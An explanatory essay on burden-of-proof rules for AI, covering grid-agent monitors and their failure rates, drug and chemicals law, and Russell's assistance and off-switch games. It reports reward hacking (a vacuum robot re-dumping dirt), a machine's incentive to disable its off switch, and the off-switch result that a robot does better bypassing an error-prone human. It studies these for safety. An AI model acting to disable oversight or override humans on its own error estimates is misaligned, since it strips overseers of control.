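# Provably Beneficial AI and the Burden of Proof

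## What it means to place the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which party must supply evidence, and which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution, so a jury that remains in doubt acquits. For artificial intelligence, one option is to let developers train and release a system, and let the system act, unless someone shows that it is harmful. Another is to make both wait until someone shows that the system is safe, or that it does good. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "provably beneficial" for systems that people can prove, under stated assumptions, to serve human preferences.

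### One switching decision under three rules

Suppose a town draws 90 megawatts (MW) over three identical power lines. Each carries 30 MW and can carry up to 50. A sensor reports that one line is overheating, and an AI agent that helps run the grid proposes to switch that line off and reroute its power over the other two, which would then carry 45 MW each. Researchers already test such agents on simulated networks. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent, built on a language model, that diagnoses faults, switches lines and runs power-flow simulations.

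Under a permissive rule, the agent may act unless someone shows harm. If no engineer presents a calculation showing that switching off the line would cause harm, the agent switches it off.

Under a safety rule, the agent may act only if someone shows that the switch is safe. The switch would leave two lines, each carrying 45 MW against a rating of 50 MW, which looks safe enough while both lines are working. Grid operators usually also want N-1 security, which means that the network can survive the loss of any single component. If one of the two lines were lost, the other would have to carry 90 MW, nearly twice its rating, so the proposal fails if the definition of "safe" includes N-1 security.

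A benefit rule instead requires someone to show that the town is better off with the line switched off than left on. That depends on whether the sensor is right. Switching the line off may save it from damage if it really is overheating, but if the sensor is faulty, the town gives up its spare capacity for nothing.

These rules rest on claims that are easy to confuse. "Nobody has shown that the switch is harmful" describes only the state of the evidence, and it is true before anyone has calculated anything. If someone has shown that the switch is not harmful, we have learned something about the grid itself. Safety and net benefit also have to be shown separately, because an agent that never touches a healthy grid is safe but useless, and a switch that helps the town on balance may still black out one street.

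The European power failure of 4 November 2006 illustrates the difference between "not shown to be harmful" and "shown not to be harmful", with human dispatchers in the place of an AI agent. That evening the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a 380-kilovolt line. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) of UCTE, the body that then coordinated continental Europe's grid operators, the companies involved had prepared this switching for the early hours of the following day, and nobody had properly checked it for the new time. EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, reports that E.ON's staff concluded at 21:30, without an N-1 calculation, that the switch would be secure. The neighbouring operator RWE ran the calculation only for its own area and found the load high but secure. When the line went off at 21:38, nobody had shown the switch to be harmful, but later analysis showed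 that the system was not N-1 secure. At 22:07, with the load on another line rising, E.ON's staff again skipped the simulation and made a connection inside a substation. They expected it to cut the current by 80 amperes, but the current rose. Minutes later the European grid broke into three islands, disrupting supply to more than 15 million households, according to Modern Power Systems.

### Harm and benefit compared with what?

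Calling an outcome harmful or beneficial means comparing it with another outcome. A common choice is the do-nothing baseline, the outcome expected if the system takes no action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) examines this baseline in machine learning, where designers who penalise a system for disturbing its surroundings must specify what the undisturbed surroundings would look like.

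A system's effects can be measured against more than one baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) begins with the state of the world when the system started work, and points out that the system then gets the blame for changes it did not cause, such as a rise in the town's demand at dusk. One alternative baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing since it started. Another, the stepwise version, is what would have happened had it skipped only its latest action. If the system switched the spare line off an hour ago and has done nothing since, the stepwise comparison shows nothing wrong with its latest step, although the town still has no spare line.

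Doing nothing is not always safe either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. In the town, inaction leaves an overheating line in service.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines harm relative to a default score instead of the do-nothing baseline. Every outcome gets a score between 0 and 1, and the modeller chooses the default score to represent the normal state of affairs. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose the default for the town is 0.9, switching the line off leads to 0.7, doing nothing leads to 0.4, and starting up a local generator would have led to 0.95. Switching the line off does good compared with doing nothing, but it counts as harm under the paper's definition because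 0.7 is below the default and the generator was available. The choice of baseline often largely determines whether an action is judged harmful.

### The five parts of a burden rule

A complete rule about the burden of proof specifies who must show what, to whom, and to what standard, as well as what happens while the matter is undecided (the default).

People often confuse the proposition to be proved with the standard of proof. "The yearly risk of a blackout is below one in a thousand" is a proposition that contains a threshold. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence for that proposition must be. A rule can set a very strict threshold but accept very weak evidence that it has been met.

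Two proposals show how the parts fit together. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) puts a monitor between a language-model agent and the controls of a power grid. The monitor tests each proposed command on a mathematical model of the grid and releases it only if the predicted result stays within set limits. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI show regulators that certain risks stay below levels the regulators have set. The paper's illustrative level for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

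| Part of the rule | Rafy's monitor | Wasil and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show | The operator, through the network model | The developer |
| Proposition | This command keeps the grid within its limits | Each listed risk is below its threshold |
| Standard | An exact calculation in the model | Technical and operational evidence that satisfies the regulator |
| To whom | The monitor | The regulator |
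| Default | No action, and referral to a human operator or a certified controller | No development or deployment |

Laying a rule out like this exposes its gaps. Wasil and colleagues' table of thresholds, which they offer only as an illustration, gives no time period for the 1 in 100,000 risk. Applying that limit to each year is different from applying it to a model's whole lifetime. The American nuclear rule they cite does include a time period, requiring designers to show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years.

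The proposals also work at different levels. Wasil and colleagues' rule determines whether a company may build or release a system, while Rafy's applies to each action the system takes. One agent can fall under both kinds of rule, and the two can set different requirements. For example, a company might be able to release a grid agent without showing that it is safe, while the grid operator still requires a check before every switching action.

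It is usually much easier to show that an action is safe than that a system is. Once the agent has named the line it wants to switch off, an engineer can complete an N-1 check for the town by working out two cases, the loss of each remaining line. A claim that the agent itself is safe has to hold for every level of demand, every fault and every instruction it might ever receive. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that a single counterexample proves a computer program unsafe, but passed tests prove it safe only if they are known to cover every case. Checking actions one at a time may miss harmful sequences, though. Rafy's monitor judges each command separately, and Rafy did not test it on such sequences.

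### Specification, world model and verifier

Showing rigorously that a system is safe requires three things, usually known by the names Dalrymple and colleagues give them. The specification is a precise statement of the property the system must have. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system, or an action, meets the specification according to the world model.

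In Rafy's monitor the specification is a list of conditions. The network must stay connected, no line may carry more than its rating, generators must stay within their limits, and cuts in supply must stay within a budget. The world model is a standard simplification of power flow, in two equations:

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

p lists the power fed in or drawn at each point of the network, A records which lines join which points, and B records how readily each line carries power. The program solves the first equation for the voltage angles θ, then uses the second to calculate the flow f on every line. Flow splits equally between identical parallel lines, which gives the town's 30 and 45 MW. The verifier compares the results with the specification.

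A verifier is sound if it never approves anything that violates the specification, and complete if it approves everything that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every command is sound and one that approves every command is complete, but achieving both is difficult. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a proving tool that must return either a checkable proof or the word "unknown". A burden-of-proof rule matters most when the answer is "unknown", because the default then determines the outcome.

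Rafy tested the monitor on a standard network with 14 connection points. In 500 trials, a random generator set up to propose mostly unsafe commands produced 421 of them. The monitor released none, and it blocked no safe commands in the benign trials. Rafy notes that the same model had labelled the commands as safe or unsafe, so the result confirms only that the program follows its own rule. The more informative experiment used an inaccurate model. When the true demand at each point differed from the measured demand by up to 20 per cent, the monitor let through 5.63 per cent of the unsafe commands. When the lines' true ratings were 20 per cent lower than the model's, it let through 30.09 per cent. This was a small simulation with invented line ratings, so the percentages will not carry over to a real grid, but the mechanism will. If the town's lines can carry only 40 MW, a monitor whose model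 rates them at 50 MW will approve a switch that overloads both of them.

An operator could add a safety margin by entering 40 MW for every line, in case the ratings are wrong. But if the lines can in fact carry 50 MW, the monitor will reject a switch that breaks no limit. The margin improves soundness but reduces completeness, and somebody has to decide how much of that trade-off to accept.

A specification can also be too weak. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists thermal limits, voltage limits and N-1 security among the constraints on a transmission grid. Rafy's specification covers only the thermal limits. With accurate ratings of 50 MW, the monitor would correctly approve the switch and leave the town one fault away from a blackout. *Math for AI safety* mentions the same kind of failure in mathematics, where a tool proves a weaker statement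 than the mathematician had in mind. No verifier can catch this, because the mistake is in what people told it to check.

### What "provable" can mean

Writers on AI safety use "proof" and "guarantee" for at least three kinds of support. For example, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts as guaranteed safe both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

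A deductive proof shows that a conclusion holds in every case its assumptions cover. Rafy gives a short proof that no released command takes the grid outside its limits. It assumes that every command passes through the monitor, that the controls carry out only released commands, and that the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. The proof is valid, but the last assumption is false for any real grid.

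A probability bound allows for error but limits its probability. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, a plan provably meets its specification according to the world model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The plan then meets the specification in the real world over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step takes an hour and ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The true probability may be much higher, but the bound does not establish that.

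An evidence-based argument draws on tests, experience and engineering judgement. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, normally takes this form, though it can include proofs and bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without the test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. By ordinary statistics, a clean record of that length supports this figure with about 63 per cent confidence. At the customary 95 per cent, it supports only an upper limit of about three failures in a million miles. Both figures assume that road conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

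A law that requires "proof of safety" might be impossible to satisfy or fairly easy, depending on what its drafters meant by "proof."

### Why each side wants the burden on the other

The best short argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know the most and can do irreversible damage. They hold the training records and can run experiments that outsiders cannot. If a regulator has to prove harm first, it may not have that proof until an accident happens. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that a known fault could lead to catastrophe even though it had not done so before.

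One objection is that the proof may be unobtainable, in which case the rule amounts to a ban. Lawyers call a demand for proof that nobody can meet *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof, and one of their remedies is to reverse the burden. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) favours a strict duty on developers to show safety, but concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of its time, and concludes that pauses in development are likely to be necessary. Pauses also harm people if the system held back would have cured or protected them, just as a grid operator who refuses every switch that nobody can prove safe will leave an overheating line in service until it fails.

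## How drug law and chemicals law divide the burden

American law assigns the burden of proof in opposite ways for medicines and industrial chemicals. A company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A chemical already on sale in 1976 can stay on sale unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows that it poses an unreasonable risk. Both rules have operated for about half a century or more, so there is a long record of which products each has allowed or blocked.

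### Drugs: from proof of fraud to proof of benefit

Medicines used to fall under the permissive rule as well. Under a 1906 law, companies could market a drug without submitting anything to the authorities. Meadows explains in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (2006) that officials had to prove a drug's label was false and misleading before they could take it off the market. After 1912 they could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if they proved that the seller intended to defraud. One former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government presented the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for the salesman.

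The law did not cover safety. In 1937 the Massengill company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a chemical relative of antifreeze and killed 107 people. The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But a drug was approved automatically if FDA did not act on its application within a set time, so a slow or undecided reviewer could let it through. Companies had filed some 13,000 applications by 1962, according to *Part III*, a chapter of FDA's official history.

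Thalidomide, a sedative, nearly reached the American market under this rule. FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* recounts that the medical officer Frances Kelsey, under pressure from the manufacturer, refused to let the application take effect because the safety data were insufficient. By late 1961 the drug's effects on newborns abroad were known. The manufacturer had meanwhile distributed more than two million tablets in the United States for "investigational use", which the law barely regulated.

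The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective for its intended use. FDA also had to approve each drug explicitly, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected. Under the effectiveness requirement, a company must show a positive benefit. A trial that compares a drug with a placebo measures the do-nothing baseline directly, because some of the patients get no active treatment.

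Thalidomide supports the effectiveness requirement less than its place in the law's history suggests, because Kelsey stopped the drug under the 1938 safety rule. The case exposed the dangers of automatic approval and loosely controlled supplies of experimental drugs, and the amendments dealt with both.

Better evidence for the requirement comes from the drugs that FDA approved between 1938 and 1962 on the basis of safety alone. FDA commissioned a review of their effectiveness in 1966. By 1984 it had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 pending. Nearly a third of the products it had judged were therefore found ineffective after years on sale.

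According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a drug counts as effective if the evidence supports at least one of the uses on its label, so some of the 2,225 may have carried other claims that failed. A drug in the failing group "lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness", but some of the 1,051 may have worked even though nobody had produced the trials to show it.

Inconclusive evidence keeps a new drug off the market, but FDA's policy is to let old drugs stay on the market while their review is open. Some reviews have lasted for decades. The agency published its final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, 64 years after the amendments, and a few cases remain open.

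### Chemicals: the regulator must show the risk

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to review new chemicals before they went on sale, but it let tens of thousands of existing ones stay on the market without safety testing. To restrict one of these, EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the Act did not define, and had to consider the economic consequences. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history based on EPA's archives, describes how the agency chose asbestos as its test case. The dangers were widely known, and a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989, ten years after it started, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos.

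Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the asbestos ban. The decision rests largely on a clause that required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. EPA had compared a world without further regulation with a world without asbestos, but the court wanted it to calculate the costs and benefits of each option in between, such as warning labels and stricter workplace rules. The court also objected to EPA's refusal to use workplaces with the best protective technology already available as its baseline, which made the ban look more beneficial than it was.

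The court also faulted EPA's calculations. EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. But it had counted only the lives saved over 13 years and had listed all later ones as "unquantified benefits". By that count, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. The judges would not let EPA use the unquantified benefits to justify that cost. EPA also had not estimated the harm from the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known carcinogens.

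Both laws use the phrase "substantial evidence", but a drug company needs it to sell a product, while EPA needed it to stop one. For the next quarter century, EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the Act.

Rothschild argues that EPA could have shown, with the information it had, that the ban's benefits exceeded its costs, although many people concluded that the statute had made the burden impossible to meet. She found that the White House budget office had obstructed the ban after industry lobbying, and that EPA's own officials had ignored risks to the general population, left out known illnesses and refused to put a monetary value on the lives saved. If she is right, the agency lost because it argued its case badly. But the outcome still depended on who had the burden of proof. If the manufacturers had needed to prove asbestos safe, an equally poor analysis from them would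 have kept it off the market.

Congress amended the Act in 2016. EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines and eliminate any unreasonable risk it finds, according to the agency's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes in *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) that the reform also removed the "least burdensome" clause and took cost out of the decision about whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA considers cost later, when it chooses a remedy. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2016), explains that EPA must publish a statement when it finds that a new chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The agency can also order companies to test new chemicals.

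EPA still bears the burden for existing chemicals, and that burden remains heavy. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a common solvent, in the first substantive court ruling on the reformed provisions. According to the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, EPA had spent ten years on the evaluation and the rule, which set a workplace limit of 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing standard. The court found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its limits and had wrongly assumed that workers wore no protective equipment.

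EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) restricts the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States. The agency announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then changed course after an outcry and promised to defend it, as the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025) reports. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges because none of the challengers had met their burden of showing that the rule injured them, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. The rule therefore stands, 47 years after EPA's first notice on asbestos, but the court did not decide whether EPA had justified it.

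### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to supply the information. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties. Larger quantities require more data. Existing substances also had to be registered, by deadlines from 2010 to 2018.

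Registration does not prove that a substance is safe, though, because the agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some closely. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The burden moves fully to the company only for listed substances of very high concern, such as certain carcinogens. To keep using one of these after a set date, a company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

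Rothschild credits Europe with making industry show that a chemical's benefits outweigh its harms, and with much greater success than the United States. Her description fits the procedure for substances of very high concern but not ordinary registration, where a company must supply evidence but doesn't have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

| Part of the rule | New drugs in the US since 1962 | Existing chemicals in the US | Registration under REACH |
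|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show | The company | EPA | The company |
| Proposition | The drug is safe and works for its stated use | The chemical poses an unreasonable risk | The file contains the required data |
| Standard | Adequate and well-controlled studies for effectiveness | Substantial evidence in the whole record | Completeness, with closer checks on some files |
| To whom | FDA | The courts, if someone sues | The European Chemicals Agency |
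| Default | No sale | Sale continues | No sale without a file |

### What the effectiveness requirement cost

The victims of a strict rule are harder to identify than those of a permissive one, such as the 107 people who died from the elixir, because nobody knows which patients a drug that never appeared would have saved. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the FDA, calls his work the first serious cost-benefit study of the agency.

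Peltzman fitted a three-variable statistical model to the number of new drugs introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict how many would have appeared afterwards without the amendments. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before 1962, and the model predicted a similar rate for later years, but the actual average was about 16. After allowing for the money consumers no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost them as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

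Critics replied that researchers might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, and that thalidomide would have made companies more cautious under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested these explanations in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. This suggests much of the decline would have happened anyway, although American regulation probably made it considerably worse.

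Another objection is that a law against ineffective drugs should be expected to reduce the number of new drugs. The efficacy review allows a rough check. If a third of the 40 new drugs a year had been ineffective and the law had removed only those, about 27 would have remained, well above 16. The comparison is loose because the review counted products and Peltzman counted new chemical compounds, but it suggests that companies also gave up on drugs that would have worked.

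Strict rules also delay the drugs that are eventually approved. The law gave FDA six months to decide on an application. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 132 applications from 1975 and found that FDA had approved 69 of them by May 1979, after an average of about 20 months. Only one had been approved within six months. Part of the remedy was to charge drug companies fees from 1992, which let FDA hire more reviewers. By 2002 its target for a decision was ten months. The same burden of proof can therefore keep patients waiting for more or less time, depending on how well the government staffs the agency that reviews the evidence.

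### Precaution on both sides

The usual argument for a strict rule is the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This weaker version lets a regulator act before the proof is complete, but it does not place the burden of proof on anyone. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, places the burden on whoever proposes the activity.

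American statutes vary on this point. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, describes a ruling on the federal toxic-waste law in which the court accepted that regulators may sometimes have to act under uncertainty. In the methylene chloride case, by contrast, the judges held that the chemicals law does not authorise "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle", as quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*.

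The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, because precautions carry their own risks. A regulator who must avoid every unproven hazard could neither approve a new drug, which might injure patients, nor withhold it, which might let them die of their disease. The asbestos ban raised the same problem, since it would have increased exposure to substitutes. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

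Defenders have replied by narrowing the principle. Sunstein himself accepts a version limited to catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applies it only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the cautious option gives up little that people care about, and the alternatives could lead to an unacceptable outcome. In such cases he recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Most decisions do not meet these conditions, so the narrower principle no longer forbids everything. But it does not help when both acting and not acting could lead to disaster, for example if a barely tested vaccine were the only hope of stopping a deadly pandemic.

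Irreversible harm supports a more general argument for waiting. A regulator who holds a product back can still release it later, but may be unable to undo the damage once it is released. Waiting is therefore useful, provided that someone uses the time to find out more. Under the 1976 Act, tens of thousands of chemicals stayed in use while nobody had a duty to test them.

### When release is worth the risk

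A simple calculation shows how much evidence is enough. Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is p. On average, releasing it is worth (1 − p)B − pL. If holding it back is worth 0, release pays only if

p < B/(B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 0.01. If p is 0.05, releasing the product now is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4, so holding it back is better, even though the product is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

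Suppose a study costs 0.1, catches 90 per cent of harmful products and raises no false alarms. The company runs the study and releases the product only if it passes. Safe products always pass, which adds 0.95 to the plan's expected value. The probability that a product is harmful and still passes is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which subtracts 0.495. The plan is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.495 − 0.1 = 0.355, more than either immediate release or refusal. A pass justifies release because it lowers the probability of harm from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

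A weaker study that caught only 80 per cent of harmful products would not be worth running, because a product that passed would still have a slightly more than 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and the right decision would still be to hold it back. The threshold therefore defines the standard of proof as evidence strong enough to bring p below B/(B + L).

The calculation also shows why accepting false alarms can make sense. If the study missed another 10 per cent of harmful products, the plan would lose 0.495. If it rejected 10 per cent of safe ones, the plan would lose only 0.095. With L = 1 instead of 99, the plan would lose just 0.005 from the extra misses, less than from the false alarms.

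The formula does not determine who should pay for the study, but it shows what happens if a company that does not bear the full loss makes the choice. Suppose the company receives the whole benefit but pays only a hundredth of the damage, 0.99 instead of 99. Immediate release is then worth about 0.90 to the company, and running the study first is worth about 0.85. The company will skip the study, although society can expect to lose 4 from immediate release.

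Sunstein's objection applies to the assumption that holding a product back is worth 0. If patients are dying for lack of a treatment and holding the drug back is worth −5, even releasing it untested, at −4, is better. The FDA makes some allowance for this. Since 1992 it has had a formal procedure for approving drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirms that patients benefit.

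### What carries over to AI

The same calculation applies to an AI system, whose developer also does not bear the full loss. A law that covered only new AI models would leave existing ones on the market without a safety review, as the Toxic Substances Control Act did with asbestos in 1976.

Proof of benefit is harder to transfer to AI, though some people have called for an AI regulator modelled on drug approval. A drug has a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, so the company can test it on people who resemble its future patients and measure an endpoint, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks. A general-purpose AI model has no single stated use, so it is unclear whom a trial should include or what it should measure.

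An AI model that accepts any instruction in ordinary language is more like an industrial chemical than a drug, because it can have many uses. EPA's 2020 assessment of methylene chloride covered 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk in 47, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, and the Fifth Circuit now requires a separate finding for each use. A regulator could assess an AI program that only reads X-rays this way, but not a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

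## Russell's assistance games and the machine that asks first

A drug trial specifies in advance what the drug should achieve, but Stuart Russell argues that nobody can do this well enough for a general-purpose machine. He proposes that the machine learn what people want while it works, and check with them when it is unsure.

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. People often write down the wrong one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. A more capable machine pursues a wrong objective more effectively and has a reason to stop people from interfering. Russell likes to say that you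 can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch.

### Three principles, and what "provably" covers

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell repeats three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's sole aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour, which includes giving orders and pressing off switches.

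The second principle is the unusual one. Russell concedes that uncertainty makes no difference if no evidence could reduce it, because the machine can replace all the possible objectives with their average. But if evidence may still arrive, waiting for it can be better than acting on the average.

The slides for Russell's 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, contain an early use of the phrase. He was still cautious about it in February 2025, when, according to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he told an Oxford audience that one can derive guarantees that "might someday underpin" such systems. The existing theorems describe a machine that finds the best strategy in a precisely defined game, not a product that a company has released. One of them states that the machine's value to the human is never negative, under certain assumptions about the machine's starting beliefs.

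The theorems also guarantee only that a machine is worth having on average. Such a machine can still occasionally do serious harm, so this guarantee is weaker in one respect than a bound on the probability of harm.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. The human's preferences depend on a quantity θ, which could stand for anything from a taste for tea to a full description of a house. The game starts with θ and the initial state of the world drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, called the prior. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the current state and choose an action, the world moves to a new state, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is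 the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. The robot tries to maximise this reward without knowing θ, and it revises its probabilities for θ as it watches the human.

The robot shares the human's payoff but doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If someone wants coffee in the morning, the robot should end up trying to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely, and took this as expert behaviour, would infer that θ lies between 0.5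 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person does better by teaching the robot than by doing the task most efficiently, and this incentive follows from the model without anyone having to program it.

### An action worth +10 or −10

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a single decision. A robot deciding whether to take an action can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

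Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human knows whether the action is good or bad, the human allows it if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the human always chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 6) and the expected loss from the bad ones (here 4), so waiting beats acting by 4. This holds even when the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, because an objection from the human is evidence that the robot's estimate was wrong.

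Both simple burden-of-proof rules do worse in this example, the one that lets the robot act by default and the one that requires a 95 per cent chance of benefit before it acts.

| Rule | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless someone shows harm | The robot acts | 2 |
| Act only if benefit is 95 per cent likely | The robot does nothing | 0 |
| Ask a human who is never wrong | Only the good action goes ahead | 6 |
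| Ask a human who is wrong one time in five | Most bad actions stop | 4 |
| Ask a human who answers at random | Half of all actions go ahead | 1 |

Under both burden rules, the decision rests on existing evidence. Asking adds new evidence, like the study in the product release calculation, but with a single question. If asking reduces the payoff by c, in the same units, then asking a perfectly informed human is worth 6 − c and remains the best choice as long as c is below 4. The theorem assumes that c is zero. But an assistant that interrupts its user hundreds of times a day takes up the user's time, and the user may stop reading the questions.

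### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot does better by ignoring the human when e is above 0.4.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the action is good with probability q and the human errs with probability e, acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10e, so acting is better whenever e is greater than 1 − q. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good will act without asking if the human is wrong more than one time in twenty, and a robot that is certain will do so if the human is ever wrong.

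*The Off-Switch Game* pairs the general result with an example in which bypassing the human is clearly right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch, because the car's instructions are clear and the child can't judge whether it is following them.

The paper's second theorem covers a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

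Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the off switch went off at random, as if lightning had struck it. The first term is the value of the information in the human's decision, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to what is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the robot learns from the human's signals. With an imperfectly rational human, the robot keeps its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

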